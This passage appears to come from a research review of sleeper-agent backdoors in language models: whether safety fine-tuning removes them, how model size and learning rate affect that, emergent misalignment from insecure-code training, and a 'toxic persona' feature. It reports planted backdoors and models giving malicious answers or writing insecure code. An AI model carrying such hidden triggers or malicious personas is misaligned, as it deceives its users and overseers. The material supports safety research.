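Distance from the target can't account for most of the differences between the rows of the sleeper-agent table. The three 70B models had the same trigger, bad behaviour and removal data, yet helpful SFT mostly worked on one and failed on the other two. All three misbehaved 100% of the time beforehand, so their measured outputs couldn't predict which removal would work. Different underlying probabilities could still explain the different results, as they may explain GRPO's uneven results, but the researchers didn't measure them.

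The effect of the optimiser is also unclear. The backdoor planted in the 70B model with a different optimiser resisted helpful SFT, but the optimiser made little difference to the durability of the 15 later backdoors. In the replication, backdoors were also less durable when planted with the kind of data that Hubinger and colleagues found made them more durable.

The results on model size are just as confusing. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in larger models survived safety training better, but in the replication, backdoors were harder to remove from the 8B models than from the 70B ones. The group later compared Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two backdoors. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly retained their backdoors better, but at a slightly higher rate this pattern disappeared. A theory based only on targets and contexts doesn't account for such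 an interaction between model size and learning rate.

The backdoor's unexplained returns during helpful SFT are also a problem, because the target never changed. The curve resembles the collapse and partial recovery of old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments. If a common push from the new examples also causes this, the backdoor would fade while the push lasts and return afterwards. Nobody has checked this for backdoors, and it wouldn't explain why only some runs show the effect.

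### Reversing broad misalignment with a few good examples

Removal spreads far more easily when no trigger separates good behaviour from bad. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The broad-trigger organism of He and colleagues came from the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the malicious behaviour with good data.

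After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous reply. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the share to 0.5%. Each run used roughly 140 examples. In the sleeper-agent experiments, helpful SFT on the 70B models used that many examples in about four steps.

On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original domain reverses more of the bad training, while data from another domain mainly stops its effects from spreading to other topics.

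They also give the most detailed evidence for a shared mechanism. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler components called features, they found one feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. The feature was more active after fine-tuning on bad data in every domain they examined.

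In their explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When it is then fine-tuned on insecure code, amplifying a malicious character lowers the loss by making that code more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more likely. If one shared feature drives the misbehaviour on every topic, a small amount of good data on any topic could weaken it. Their evidence is stronger than Bouger and colleagues' correlations because they intervened on the feature directly.

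Coverage explains part of the contrast with the sleeper agents. The misaligned GPT-4o misbehaved on everyday questions, so ordinary requests for health advice were among the kinds of prompts where the problem appeared. A sleeper agent already behaves well on everyday questions, so training on them corrects nothing. Task inference, extended to characters, is also consistent with the contrast. Each good answer is evidence against the malicious character, and the misaligned GPT-4o had no trigger to bring that character back.

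But a trigger may still exist here and only be harder to notice, as with the models in *Conditional misalignment*. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this specific kind of misalignment and doesn't mean that light fine-tuning can fix other kinds.

### When training changes a production model elsewhere

Planted behaviours are artificial, so the group that ran the sleeper-agent replication also tested unmodified production models, mostly a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They looked for pairs of instructions where the model obeys both, trained it on one and tested it on the other. In one case, every training prompt asked for an answer in English and in capitals, while the test prompts asked for Spanish and capitals. If the trained model answers the test prompts in English, the training has spread to prompts outside the training set, despite their explicit request for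 Spanish.

Removal spread beyond the training prompts surprisingly often. The model usually kept at least 90% of its general knowledge score, and mixing in other instruction-following data made little difference. Other abilities fell in some runs at high learning rates, but as few as ten further examples often restored them, which suggests that training had suppressed those abilities rather than destroyed them.

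Removal spread beyond the training prompts most reliably after SFT on another model's answers. It spread less often after reinforcement learning or self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers. The distance argument predicts this order, because another model's answers are further from the current distribution. The advantage of using another model's answers shrank when the model also had to keep its scores on hard maths and detailed instructions, since self-distillation lowered those scores less.

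Two details don't fit. The first is that the other model also followed the test instructions correctly. None of the target outputs showed the behaviour the student ended up with, so the student can't have copied it from them.

The second is that self-distillation spread at all. When the target is the model's own distribution, the divergence and the expected gradient both start at zero, so matching alone should change nothing on any prompt. But real training uses a limited sample of answers, so individual updates aren't zero, and the model drifts away from the fixed answers as it trains. This noise could move the weights, but it doesn't explain why they would move towards ignoring one particular instruction.

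The researchers consider an explanation based on regularisation. If a model's output is u + v × c, where c is a flag that is always 0 in training, then v does not affect the training loss, and a penalty on large weights gradually shrinks v to zero. Setting the flag to 1 in a later test then has no effect on the output. This resembles their clearest result, in which training on prompts of the form "if the flag is 0, do X, otherwise do Y", with the flag always at 0, almost always taught the model to do X regardless of the flag.

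However, explicit weight decay looks too weak to explain the results of short fine-tuning runs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a typical decay setting of 0.01, an unused weight shrinks by about 0.1% in 1,000 steps. The researchers also argue that weight decay should weaken every unused ability at a similar rate, but the model kept most of them.

Variety in the training prompts reduced the spread. When the prompts asked for English, French or German at random, the model had to keep using the language instruction, and it still answered in Spanish when a test prompt asked for Spanish. When the training prompts asked only for three varieties of English, the model went back to answering in English. Varied training prompts can therefore limit the spread of removal, contrary to the usual advice for developers who want it to spread. They cover more contexts, but they can also teach the model to keep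 distinguishing between them.

Beyond these trends, whether training carried over to other prompts depended on small details. Training on English carried over to prompts that asked for Spanish, but not vice versa. A model trained to mention plants didn't follow a later request to mention animals, while one trained to mention elephants still mentioned cats on request. The researchers guess that no short theory will predict all of these cases.
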